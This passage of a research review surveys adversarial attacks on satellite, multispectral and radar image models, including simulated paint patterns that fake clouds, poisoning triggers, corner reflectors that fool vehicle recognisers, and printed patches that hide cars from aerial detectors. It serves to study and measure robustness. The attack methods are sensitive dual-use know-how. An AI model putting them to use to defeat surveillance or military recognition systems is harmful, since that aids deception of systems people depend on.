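No published study appears to have run a full gradient-based attack on Prithvi, SatMAE, DOFA or CROMA. This is less certain for Clay, another open model pretrained on satellite data. *DARN* attacked TerraMind, but only with a single-step attack that was too weak to measure the encoder's robustness.

The closest evidence comes from small networks trained for one task and from masked autoencoders trained on photographs. In a 2021 simulation, patterns painted on the ground fooled a three-band cloud detector in about four out of five scenes, but a 13-band version in only one out of 25. In a 2023 comparison on everyday photographs, classifiers trained using masked reconstruction were less resistant to attack than those trained using any of the four alternatives. The first result suggests that multispectral models may be harder to attack than ordinary ones,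 and the second suggests they may be easier. Both results depend on conditions that may not hold for a geospatial foundation model.

### An experiment that would be easy to run

Li and colleagues observed in 2025 that earlier robustness research in remote sensing had dealt only with task-specific models. Direct attacks on foundation models are still missing from the research, although no technical obstacle prevents them. NASA and IBM have published the weights of Prithvi-EO-2.0, along with a version fine-tuned to map floods. *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (2026) used that flood model as released and measured an overlap of 81.7% with the true water area on test images. An attacker can download the same model and have white-box access to it.

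Prithvi is also a realistic target. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) calls it the most accessible geospatial foundation model for operational use within NASA's Earth-science data systems. The flood mapper joins the encoder to a decoder trained on 446 labelled images from 11 floods, and marks a pixel as flooded if its predicted probability of flooding exceeds 0.5. Each input is 512 by 512 pixels in six bands (blue, green, red and three in the infrared), or about 1.57 million values. Projected gradient descent could adjust all of them to lower the probability below 0.5 wherever there is water.

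A perturbation budget of 8/255, which is barely visible in a photograph, equals 0.031 on a reflectance scale from 0 to 1. Clear water reflects only a few per cent of near-infrared light and even less in the short-wave infrared, so a change of that size could double the value of a water pixel. At that budget, an attack might succeed only because it made water look like wet soil. A separate limit for each band, based on the sensor's noise, would be a fairer test.

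Where the user keeps the head private, *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* offers a ready procedure. The attacker subtracts the encoder's average feature vector, then takes 50 gradient steps that make the features of the perturbed image as dissimilar as possible from those of the original. The paper applies this to 18 photographic encoders, including masked autoencoders of three sizes, and compares the result with an attack that knows the head:

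η = 100 × (P_features − P_clean) / (P_head − P_clean)

Here P_clean is performance without an attack, P_features is performance under the attack on the features, and P_head is performance under the attack that uses the head. If η is 100%, an attacker who doesn't know the head can lower performance as much as one who does. Measuring η for Prithvi would show how much protection a private head provides.

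### More bands in the linear bound

In the linear example from the first section, the largest possible shift was 4.7 for three bands, and how much it grew with more bands depended on how training changes the weights. The table extends the example to Prithvi's six bands and the 12 bands in Sentinel-2's Level-2A product.

| What stays constant as bands are added | 3 bands | 6 bands | 12 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
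| Average size of a weight | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Overall length of w | 4.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Sum of the absolute weights | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The last row describes a model whose extra bands repeat the first three. It can split each band's weight equally among four copies, which leaves both the score and the bound unchanged. Neighbouring Sentinel-2 bands are strongly correlated, so a real model probably falls between the extremes. Robustness also depends on how far the clean scores lie from the decision threshold. If the infrared bands separate water from land more clearly, that distance is larger, and the attacker has to shift the scores further.

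An attacker can change nine of the 12 bands without altering the true-colour picture. If the weights are equal in size, this produces three-quarters of the maximum shift, or 14.2 in the first row.

Natural materials have smooth, characteristic spectra, so arbitrary changes to single bands should look suspicious. A digital attacker can avoid this by keeping the altered spectrum smooth. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) shows the spectrum of a cancer pixel before and after an attack. The altered curve is still smooth but closer to that of healthy tissue, and the classifier then tends to label such tissue as normal. The same approach should work on a spectrum of six or 12 bands, where a filter has fewer points at which to detect an irregularity.

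### Painting a false cloud

The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 satellite carried a small network called CloudScout to discard cloudy images in orbit and transmit only clear ones. An adversary who makes a clear scene look cloudy to the network therefore removes the image before any analyst sees it. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) rebuilt CloudScout from its published description and attacked their version with full knowledge of its weights. It used three Sentinel-2 bands, two at the blue end of the spectrum and one in the near infrared, and was 95% accurate on ordinary images.

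The attack inserts a square pattern of 100 by 100 pixels, less than 4% of the image, and places no limit on how far those pixels may change. To keep the pattern physically possible, Du and colleagues measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints and required every pixel to be a mixture of them:

p = C · σ(a)

C is a table of the 80 paints in 13 bands, and σ(a) gives mixing proportions that add up to one. The attacker then minimises

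L = −Σₖ log f(xₖ) + 5Φ + 0.05Ω

where f(xₖ) is the detector's confidence that scene k, with the pattern inserted, is cloudy. Φ is the average distance from each pixel to the nearest single paint, which favours patterns that need little mixing. Ω is the visible difference between the pattern and the chosen background, and camouflages it. The experimenters optimised the pattern on 2,000 clear scenes and tested it on 400 others, all on a computer.

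| Detector | Pattern | Scenes still labelled clear (%) | Average confidence in cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bands | None | 100 | 0.05 |
| Three bands | Any reflectance | 3 | 0.95 |
| Three bands | Paint mixtures | 12 | 0.83 |
| Three bands | Nearly pure paints | 19 | 0.75 |
| Three bands | Nearly pure paints, camouflaged for hills | 28 | 0.70 |
| Three bands | Nearly pure paints, camouflaged for desert | 37 | 0.61 |
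| Three bands, wider layers | Nearly pure paints | 38 | 0.60 |
| Three bands, more layers | Nearly pure paints | 25 | 0.73 |
| 13 bands | Nearly pure paints | 96 | 0.14 |

Each requirement of the physical world cost the attacker some success. A paint fixes the reflectance in every band at once, so an attacker who wants a particular near-infrared value has to accept the blue that comes with it. Against a linear detector with 13 bands, a digital attacker could set each pixel to any of 8,192 combinations of high and low values, whereas a painter could never do better than the best of the 80 paints. (A mixture gives an average of its ingredients' scores, so one pure paint is always at least as good.)

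The pattern also has to be large. At 20 metres per pixel, it would cover four square kilometres, about the size of an airport. Splitting the same area into four smaller squares left between 62% and 87% of scenes correctly labelled, depending on their spacing.

Du and colleagues suggest that the 13-band detector resisted the attack because the attacker had to bias all its channels at once. Making a three-band detector about twice as large gave far less protection, so the bands evidently matter. But two other explanations are at least as plausible as the number of bands. One is that Sentinel-2's band 10 detects thin, high cloud at a wavelength where water vapour absorbs nearly all light from the ground. Paint cannot brighten that band, so a detector that relies on it would be hard to fool from the ground.

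The other explanation is an artefact of the simulation, which multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight to imitate the view from orbit. Level-1C images already have the strength of incoming sunlight divided out, so this step, as described, would make the simulated paints much too dark in the short-wave infrared, where sunlight is weak and many clouds are bright. This would hardly affect the three-band detector, which uses no short-wave infrared, but it would make the attack on the 13-band one harder. Repeating the test with corrected paints, and with a 12-band detector that omits band 10, would distinguish between the explanations.

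Du and colleagues also did not try the unrestricted pattern on the 13-band detector. Their result therefore supports the claim that real materials limit a physical attacker, but leaves open whether extra bands hinder someone who can edit the file. They credit two 2018 papers by Ortiz and colleagues with observing that attacks generalise from RGB to multispectral images, presumably meaning that the same methods work on both.

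### Where the network combines its bands

A network can stack all bands into one input (early fusion) or process them in separate branches and join the features near the end (late fusion). Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, compared the two on images with red, green, blue and near-infrared bands. For classification they used about 14,700 satellite images of aircraft in five roles, such as fighter and large civil transport. To measure how much a model relied on the infrared, they swapped each image's infrared band for that of another image and computed the relative drop in accuracy,

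(A − A_swapped) / A

where A is accuracy on the original images. They did the same for the three colour bands.

Early-fusion classifiers relied more on colour than on infrared, while late-fusion classifiers relied more on infrared. This may be because colour makes up three of the four input bands in early fusion but only half of the joined feature vector in late fusion. That explanation does not fit the segmentation results, where both designs relied more on colour and late fusion did so more strongly. However, those results come from only one segmentation model of each type.

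An attacker might use such scores to decide which band to alter, but the scores measure how the model responds to ordinary changes, not optimised ones. Godfrey and colleagues tested only natural corruptions. When these affected every band, classifiers with and without infrared lost similar amounts of accuracy.

The same group tested a data poisoning attack in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023). In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training set so that the trained model makes a chosen error whenever a trigger appears. The researchers altered 10% of the training images. In two versions of the attack, they used a black line or square as the trigger and trained the model to label foliage as buildings. In the third, they covered buildings with a foliage texture but kept the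 original labels, so that the model would learn to label that texture as a building.

The next table compares those results with the models' performance in simulated snow and haze. The overlap columns show agreement with the true regions, from 0 to 100, and the last three columns show the percentage of targeted pixels to which the models gave the attacker's label.

| Bands | Clean overlap | Snow | Haze | Line trigger | Square trigger | Texture trigger |
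|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near infrared only | 75.7 | 60 | 67 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Colour only | 76.1 | 46 | 47 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 90.5 |
| Both, early fusion | 76.9 | 65 | 61 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Both, late fusion | 76.4 | 50 | 53 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 91.1 |

In Bishoff and colleagues' experiment, adding an infrared band to colour imagery gave no useful protection against a poisoned training set. The extra band raised the attacker's success by at most 1.3 points over colour alone, and lowered it for two of the six combinations of trigger and fusion method. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that the band improves performance at the expense of adversarial robustness, but these differences are too small to support that conclusion. The paper also reports no repeated poisoning runs that would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

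The infrared helped much more in bad weather. Early fusion kept 19 points more overlap than colour alone in snow and 14 points more in haze. The experimenters had made both disturbances weaker in the infrared band, because fresh snow reflects less there and haze scatters less light. That is realistic for weather, but an attacker with access to the file has no reason to perturb the infrared less. Bishoff and colleagues also note that late fusion did improve resistance to adversarial perturbations in earlier work on detectors that combine a camera with laser ranging. They leave to future work whether models with more than four bands are more or less vulnerable.

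### Transfer from photographic encoders

A perturbation computed on an ImageNet network may fail on a multispectral encoder because the two learned from different data and may respond to quite different patterns. ImageNet networks learn to recognise things such as dogs and furniture. *Now We Know?* (2026), a comparison of two geospatial models, lists TerraMind's training data as Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images, land-cover and vegetation maps, elevation, coordinates and captions.

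A perturbation also loses strength when the two models use different bands. One made with an ImageNet network covers only red, green and blue, so it reaches three of Prithvi's six bands. If the weights are equal in size, it can produce at most half of the possible shift, or a quarter in a 12-band model. The shift shrinks further if the two models' gradients differ in sign at some of the altered values. If the signs match at a share q of those values, the shift is 2q − 1 times what changing them could achieve. With 60% agreement, the attacker keeps a fifth of that quarter in a 12-band model, which reduces the shift from 18.9 to 0.9 in the example with constant average weights.

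Shared starting weights could restore some of this transferability. Godfrey and colleagues started their classifiers from ImageNet weights and copied the pretrained first-layer filters for red to the infrared band. An attacker who guessed this could copy the red part of a perturbation into the infrared band. Fine-tuning would weaken the match between the two sets of filters but might not remove it. Shared pretraining on photographs may already have helped the adversarial patterns of Bai and colleagues transfer between network architectures. It could do the same for attacks on Prithvi, CROMA or SatMAE, depending on their starting weights, which are unconfirmed.

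A shared transformer design may also make transfer easier, as Yu and colleagues' change-detection results suggest for three-band images. No published experiment appears to have measured transfer from a photographic encoder to a multispectral one, so all of these arguments remain untested for that case.

### The robustness of masked reconstruction

Prithvi, SatMAE, DOFA and CROMA were all trained at least partly by masked reconstruction, and research on photographs gives some reason to worry about the robustness of models trained this way. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of pretraining a ViT-B/16 transformer. They fine-tuned each version on ImageNet, attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several methods,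 and measured the percentage of images it labelled correctly.

| Pretraining | What the network learned to predict | No attack | Gradient descent, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | Gradient descent, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Class labels | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| MoCo v3 | Which views match | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| BEiT | Codes for hidden patches | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
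| PeCo | Codes for hidden patches | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | Pixel values of hidden patches | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The masked autoencoder was the least robust in every test at the smaller budget. The gap is large under gradient descent, but the whole group scored low. AutoAttack reduced the scores of all five classifiers to 0.4% or less at 1/255, an eighth of the budget in *DARN*, which suggests that without a defence, the choice of pretraining affects only how quickly a model fails.

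Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model predicts. A masked autoencoder predicts the pixel values of hidden patches, including fine texture, and may come to depend on that texture. Adversarial perturbations of photographs consist mostly of fine texture. BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, but they predict which of a fixed set of codes summarises each patch's content, so they need not reproduce every detail. Removing fine detail from clean images reduced the masked autoencoder's accuracy more than that of the other models, which supports this explanation.

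*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) describes the same kind of encoder as robust. Its fine-tuned masked autoencoder kept a stable accuracy on ImageNet under a wide range of blur, and also when the patches with the highest attention were hidden. The findings are compatible, because blur is not optimised to cause errors and hiding patches resembles the encoder's own training. The second test uses the model's attention to choose which patches to hide, but it doesn't involve searching for the change that would most alter the output.

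The fine-texture explanation is doubtful for satellite encoders. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Gaussian blur hardly affected SatMAE's accuracy on aerial scenes, although it should have if SatMAE depended heavily on fine detail. Haze, which changes broad areas evenly, reduced accuracy severely. The benchmark used three-band images, so the result may not hold for SatMAE on Sentinel-2 data. Texture also means something different at 10 or 30 metres per pixel, where a single pixel may contain a whole building and fine detail is often what the user wants to map.

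Masking might even help if it hides bands as well as places, because the network then learns to infer one band from the others and may depend less on any band that an attacker has altered. Qi, Gong and colleagues (2022) built a classifier on this idea in *Masked Spatial-Spectral Autoencoders Are Excellent Hyperspectral Defenders*. It combines masking along the spectrum with a second network that links related pixels to spread out the effect of an attack. They report better resistance than existing classifiers and defences on three hyperspectral datasets. These results do not show that an encoder pretrained by masking alone would resist attacks, because the classifier also relies on the second network and serves only one task.

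If Huang and colleagues' account is correct, Prithvi and SatMAE, which were trained to reconstruct pixel values, should be easier to attack than TerraMind, which was trained with tokens similar to BEiT's. The three models also differ in size and training data, so a convincing test would pretrain one architecture twice on the same Sentinel-2 images, once with pixel targets and once with token targets, and attack both versions through identical heads.

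## Evidence on radar encoders

No one appears to have published an adversarial test of a radar foundation model. The evidence on radar comes from much smaller networks that classify the vehicles in an image, a task called automatic target recognition. Most of the studies use MSTAR, a dataset for which American defence agencies collected radar images of ten military vehicles in the 1990s.

In two recent studies, attackers with full knowledge of a neural network for radar images fooled it in about 69% and 79% of attempts. In one of the studies, the rate reached 99.2%, but only when the viewing angle was known and the attack was tested on the same image used to compute it. Later work gives only weak support to an older claim that radar attacks transfer between models more readily than optical ones, and the design of the MSTAR dataset may explain much of the apparent difference.

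### What an attacker has to change

Each radar pixel combines the echoes of many small surfaces. Depending on their exact distances from the antenna, these waves reinforce or cancel one another, which leaves a grainy pattern called speckle even on a uniform field. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEarth-SAR*, describe speckle as multiplicative, meaning that it grows with the brightness of the surface. The usual measure is the equivalent number of looks,

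ENL = (μ / σ)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the pixel values in a uniform area. At an ENL of 4, σ is half of μ, so speckle typically moves a pixel with a mean of 100 by about 50 steps on a 255-step scale. That is six times a common attack budget of 8 steps. Speckle still offers little protection, because its effects largely cancel out, like those of random noise in the linear example.

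Researchers disagree about how much an attacker needs to hide. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that radar images contain so little information that an effective attack tends to be more visible than in a photograph. Large dark areas probably contribute, since adding 8 to a pixel value of 4 triples it, while adding 8 to a value of 200 raises it by only 4%. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) consider visibility less important, because people find radar images hard to interpret and rely on software to do it. An analyst also has no unaltered copy for comparison, and so may miss a change that would be obvious side by side.

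Radar images depend heavily on the viewing angle. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points, where metal corners and flat faces reflect the pulse straight back, and the side facing away from the radar stays dark. If the vehicle turns, some points fade and others appear. The radar also illuminates the ground from the side, so tall objects seem to lean towards it and cast shadows that contain no echo. A recogniser has to learn how each vehicle appears from many directions, and an attack that works from one direction may fail from another.

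An attacker who can edit the stored image may change any pixel. One who can only place objects in the scene changes the radar's echo, which the system then processes into an image. Lemeire and colleagues treat this processing as linear. If S is the original scene, A is what the attacker adds, and O turns a scene into an image, then

O(S + A) ≈ O(S) + O(A)

The second term acts as the perturbation δ, but it has to be a signal that a real object could return at that angle. The approximation leaves out echoes that bounce between the added object and the vehicle.

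### Radar foundation models

SARATR-X and SAR-JEPA are encoders designed for target recognition that learn from unlabelled radar images. SARATR-X uses masked reconstruction, but to keep the encoder from learning speckle, it predicts gradients instead of raw pixel values in the hidden parts of the image. (Here a gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring areas, not the slope of a loss function.) SAR-JEPA, described in the 2024 paper *Predicting Gradient Is Better*, uses a similar prediction target.

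This choice of target might affect robustness. If masked autoencoders are fragile because they depend on fine texture, as Huang and colleagues suspected, an encoder trained to ignore speckle might be more robust. However, Lemeire and colleagues describe existing radar attacks that suppress speckle and alter the remaining features, so an attacker could alter the same features that such an encoder keeps.

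Ye and colleagues instead built CrossEarth-SAR from the general-purpose encoder DINOv2, copying the single radar channel three times to fit its input. They then trained all the weights further on about 200,000 radar images. Some of the labels came from a model that had segmented optical images of the same places. CrossEarth-SAR therefore belongs with RemoteCLIP among the general-purpose encoders trained further on overhead images, although it has more than a billion parameters and its later training used only radar images.

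This history suggests a simple transfer experiment. An attacker could compute a perturbation on the public DINOv2 weights, using the feature attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, and apply it to CrossEarth-SAR. The attacker could also use the published CrossEarth-SAR weights directly, because Ye and colleagues freeze the encoder when they adapt the model to a new task.

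The architecture of CrossEarth-SAR may offer attackers another target. In each block, a router sends every image patch to a few of several small networks, called experts. It chooses them using the patch's features and three statistics of the whole image: the spread of edge directions, the strength of speckle and the variation in brightness between areas. A small perturbation would probably not change the statistics much, but it might change the features enough to send a patch to the wrong expert. It is unknown whether the routing makes the model more fragile.

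Ye and colleagues tested the model on 22 segmentation benchmarks in which the test images differ from the training images in region, polarisation, wavelength band, platform or data representation. It scored best on 20 of them. The benchmarks are a demanding test of performance on unfamiliar data, but they measure only average-case robustness.

### What FM4SAR-Bench measures

*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) rates 116 foundation models relevant to radar: 76 vision models and 40 vision-language models. Each is scored from one to five on six dimensions: influence, architecture, adaptation to radar, training data, reported performance on radar tasks, and openness. The scores are based on publications about the models, not on new experiments. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, read the publications and proposed scores for most criteria, and human reviewers made the final decisions.

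None of Chen and colleagues' six dimensions covers adversarial robustness. They acknowledge that engineers care about security, but say that developers report too little about it to evaluate it consistently. For engineering deployment, they weight reported performance and openness at 35% each. SARATR-X, SAR-JEPA and CrossEarth-SAR receive the top mark for openness, which requires public code, weights and training scripts. An attacker therefore has at least grey-box access to systems built on them.

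Robustness tests may exist even though the ratings contain no robustness scores, because the ratings would not include an experiment from a model's own paper. It is unconfirmed whether the papers that introduced SARATR-X and SAR-JEPA contain one. Developers of both models appear to have worked on the ratings alongside researchers who have published attacks on radar recognition, so a single group seems to have the expertise to run such a test.

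### Attacks on stored radar images

SRAW, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. It uses the network's gradients to find the distortion that most increases the error. It can move the surroundings further than the centre, where the vehicle is, because Zhang and colleagues believe that radar recognisers depend too much on the background.

The SRAW attack was tested on eight networks, both convolutional and transformer, that correctly classified between 96% and 99.7% of unaltered MSTAR images. On average, SRAW succeeded on 78.62% of the images that a network had originally classified correctly, compared with 72.95% for projected gradient descent. Its highest success rate, 85.94%, was on Swin-T, a transformer, so using a transformer did not by itself protect against the attack. All of these results come from white-box attacks.

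The margin over the other attacks may not be reliable, because those attacks seem weaker than they should be. Single-step FGSM had a higher success rate than projected gradient descent on three of the eight networks, which should rarely happen with full access and the same budget. The distortion reported for FGSM corresponds to a typical change of about 7 steps out of 255, a generous budget against a network without defences. Better-tuned attacks would probably have fooled these recognisers more often, so the 20 to 30% of images on which the attacks failed should not count as evidence of resistance.

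SRAW also succeeded against an adversarially trained ResNet on 62.95% of images, compared with 48.33% for projected gradient descent. *ARMOR* (2026) and *FACTUAL* (2024) apply adversarial training to radar recognition, but with convolutional networks rather than foundation models.

Zhang and colleagues report that SRAW's images look more natural than those of competing attacks, but SRAW came first on only two of their three similarity measures, one by a narrow margin. It came fifth of nine on the third, which is based on differences in pixel values. They concede that producing such a distortion in a real radar return "remains challenging". SRAW is therefore mainly useful to an attacker who can alter the stored file.

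Other researchers restrict digital attacks to changes that resemble real radar echoes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) uses a standard mathematical model of the bright points that objects produce. Lemeire and colleagues object that the method can put these points in radar shadow, where a real object would return no signal. An attacker therefore could not necessarily create every echo that looks plausible.

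*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) changes the scattering properties of a simulated three-dimensional vehicle and then generates the radar image. On simulated images of a T-72 tank, it reports outperforming other attacks by more than 30% on convolutional networks and more than 13% on transformers. The comparison covers universal perturbations, patches and random changes to the scattering properties. Because both the vehicle and the images are simulated, the result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on measured radar data.

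*SAR-AE-SFP* also found that, within one family of networks, the more complex ones were easier to fool. The 2022 scattering-model paper cites an earlier radar study with a similar conclusion. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for optical scenes, where deep networks resisted attack better than shallow ones. Foundation models are far larger than any of the radar recognisers, but that does not necessarily make them easier to fool. A large network trained on a few thousand images may be fragile because it has memorised them, whereas a foundation model is trained on much more data.

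### Simulated reflectors at known and unknown angles

In SAIPAS, Lemeire and colleagues study an attacker who cannot edit the image but can put corner reflectors on or near a vehicle. These are passive metal objects that return a strong echo and appear as bright points in the image. The researchers simulated the echoes, added them to MSTAR images, and searched for arrangements that increased the recogniser's average error over many viewing angles. Their main target was AConvNet, a small convolutional network designed for radar, which classified 99.6% of unaltered test images correctly.

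The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack caused AConvNet to misclassify.

| Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Reflectors | Images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 40.7 |
| None | 4 | 69.1 |
| None | 8 | 82.2 |
| None, with random placement | 4 | 7.4 |
| Within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3 |
| Exact | 1 | Up to 99.2 |

Randomly placed bright points rarely fooled the network, so most of the attack's effect came from optimising their arrangement. When Lemeire and colleagues computed the attack from very few views, with training images 90 degrees apart, it still fooled the network in 37.0% of cases.

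The 99.2% for an exactly known angle is much less informative than the 69.1% for unknown angles. The researchers optimised the reflector on one image and tested it on that same image, so the result doesn't show what happens when the predicted angle is slightly wrong. According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier simulated physical attacks also assumed an exactly known angle, so their high success rates need the same caution.

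Even the test at unknown angles covers a limited range of directions. MSTAR contains views from all around each vehicle, but seven of the ten vehicles were imaged at only two elevation angles, two degrees apart. The other three were imaged at four, spread over 30 degrees. The 69.1% therefore applies to a radar that may approach from any compass direction, but at nearly the same elevation angle for most of the vehicles.

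The result also depends on how bright the simulated reflectors are. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose the reflectors' peak brightness, which they set at half that of a typical vehicle. The attacker has to know the radar's technical specification and place every reflector precisely. The simulation does not account for the vehicle blocking a reflector from view. According to Lemeire and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated this type of attack on a working radar.

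Lemeire and colleagues tested transfer among five networks trained on MSTAR by computing arrangements on one network, the surrogate, and applying them to the others. Arrangements computed on AConvNet misled AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, compared with 69.1% for AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on the other networks were less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target for every surrogate. In this simulation, an attacker can therefore succeed without access to the victim's network, but the outcome depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

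### Whether radar attacks transfer more readily

Xu and colleagues repeat a finding that adversarial examples made from radar images tend to transfer between models better than those made from optical images, and conclude that radar recognisers are easier to attack. Lemeire and colleagues repeat the claim and add that radar attacks have higher success rates. They give its source as *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), by L. Chen and five co-authors, a different team from the one behind FM4SAR-Bench.

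Others have cited the claim without its conditions. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lemeire and colleagues specify the networks, images or perturbation budgets behind it. The 2022 scattering-model paper makes a weaker claim, that attacks transfer well between radar recognisers, and does not compare radar with optical images. A fair comparison of the two sensors would need similar networks, equal perturbation budgets, and optical and radar datasets of similar size and variety. Otherwise, the difference might come from the datasets.

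Later work does not settle whether this claim is true. The transfer from AConvNet to AlexNet agrees with it, but the weaker results from the other surrogates do not. Zhang and colleagues list transferability among their paper's keywords but report no results across networks. Lemeire and colleagues say that the claim cannot be extended to physical attacks, because the methods for radar and optical sensors differ too much. They also cite five papers from 2022 and 2023 that try to make radar attacks more transferable, which suggests that transfer is not always easy.

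Attacks probably transfer well partly because the surrogate and victim usually learn from the same images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) observes that existing attacks use either the victim itself or a surrogate trained on the victim's data, such as MSTAR, and start from real radar measurements of the target. A real attacker may have none of these, so the paper proposes a harder test in which the attacker learns from synthetic images and the victim from measured ones. If transfer drops sharply in this test, much of the earlier success came from the shared data.

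The composition of MSTAR is another reason networks make the same mistakes. The version used for SAIPAS has about 7,400 images, but Lemeire and colleagues note that all images of a given vehicle show the same physical scene from different angles. The ground around a vehicle therefore identifies its class almost as reliably as the vehicle does. Any network trained on these images can learn to use the ground as a shortcut, and a perturbation that disrupts this shortcut in one network may disrupt it in others.

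Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for the shortcut. Their heat maps, which mark the areas that most influence a network's decision, often highlight the background more than the vehicle. Their attack results are less conclusive, because allowing more distortion in either the background or the centre generally raised the success rate, and they did not report a test that distorted the background alone. A better experiment would be to train networks on vehicles shown against many different backgrounds and measure whether transfer declines.

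High test accuracy does not rule out the shortcut, because the test images are very similar to the training images. Zhang and colleagues and Lemeire and colleagues both divided MSTAR into training and test sets, and Zhang and colleagues did so at random. At some elevations, the dataset has almost 300 views of a vehicle, about 1.2 degrees apart. After a random split, most test images therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set that shows the same vehicle on the same ground.

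The small number of classes may also help attacks transfer between networks. Xu and colleagues report that two early studies found the wrong predictions for attacked radar images concentrated in a few classes. An untargeted attack succeeds on a second network if that network predicts any wrong class. If several networks tend to predict the same few classes when their usual cues fail, a perturbation need not match the details of each network to fool them all.

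Radar foundation models may have the same problems. Chen and colleagues warn that few public radar datasets exist, and that the same images often appear in both pretraining and evaluation. An attack computed on a small MSTAR recogniser might transfer to a foundation model partly because both were trained on MSTAR. To distinguish this effect from a general weakness of radar encoders, an experimenter would have to attack a model such as SARATR-X using datasets absent from its pretraining, both to train the surrogate and to test the attack.

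## Simulated and field tests of physical attacks on overhead recognition

An adversary who cannot access the stored image can still change what the sensor records, for example by placing a printed pattern on the roof of a vehicle. Researchers have simulated such attacks since at least 2018 and have photographed real prints from above since 2021, with conflicting results. In one field test, printed patches cut a car detector's confidence by 25 to 80% at heights of 40 and 60 metres. In another, filmed mostly from about 120 metres, the patches had no useful effect. A third, in 2026, found no effect but could not rule out a small one. None of the three tests used satellite images or attacked a geospatial foundation model.

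### Simulated patches on satellite and drone images

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, ran what they believed to be the first adversarial experiments on visible-light satellite images. They digitally inserted a flat, opaque square into the centre of each scene and used the image's recorded resolution to keep the square the same size in metres. The images came from Functional Map of the World (fMoW), which shows the same places on different dates. A single pattern for each place had to work on every date, despite changes in crops and light.

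The attacker knew the weights of the convolutional network under attack and tried to make it assign one of four chosen labels, such as "hospital" or "crop field".

| Width of the square | Images used to compute it | Attacker's label (%) | Any wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5 | 43.2 |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3 | 51.7 |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
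| 50 m | 4 | 53.1 | 67.3 |

These rates are weaker evidence about future satellite passes than they seem, because they appear to include the images used to compute the pattern. Each of the 66 sequences had at least eight usable images, so a pattern that worked only on the four used to compute it could score up to 50%. In one example, a pattern that made the network label a helipad as an office building failed on a second, very similar image of the same helipad.

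In the last column, a square 50 metres wide can cover the building that gives a scene its label, and the experiment had no random square for comparison. Czaja and colleagues also kept only images with little cloud, a high sun and a viewing angle within 30 degrees of vertical, which are easy conditions for an attacker.

Patch camouflage applies the same idea to military objects. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) for aircraft and ships, which are too large to hide easily under nets. They varied the size, position, number and conspicuousness of the patches, and found that a patch covering a small part of an object could hide the whole object from a detector. The detector was YOLOv2, an ordinary object detector, trained on aerial images, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*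 (2022). Adhikari and colleagues call such patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage, but they never printed one and photographed it from the air.

### Printed patches on cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed their patches. The team overlaps with the one that simulated painted clouds. They attacked YOLOv3, a later version of the same detector, which they had trained on everyday photographs and then on overhead images of cars. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

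They measured the effect by the objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The table gives the average score with the patch as a percentage of the average score without it, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Place and height | Car | Conditions | Roof patch | Strips on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Parked in sun | 25.1 | 42.9 |
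| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Parked in shade | 25.5 | – |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Moving | 34.3 | – |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Parked in sun | 28.5 | 74.8 |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Parked in shade | 19.7 | – |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Moving | 28.6 | – |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Parked in sun | 50.9 | – |
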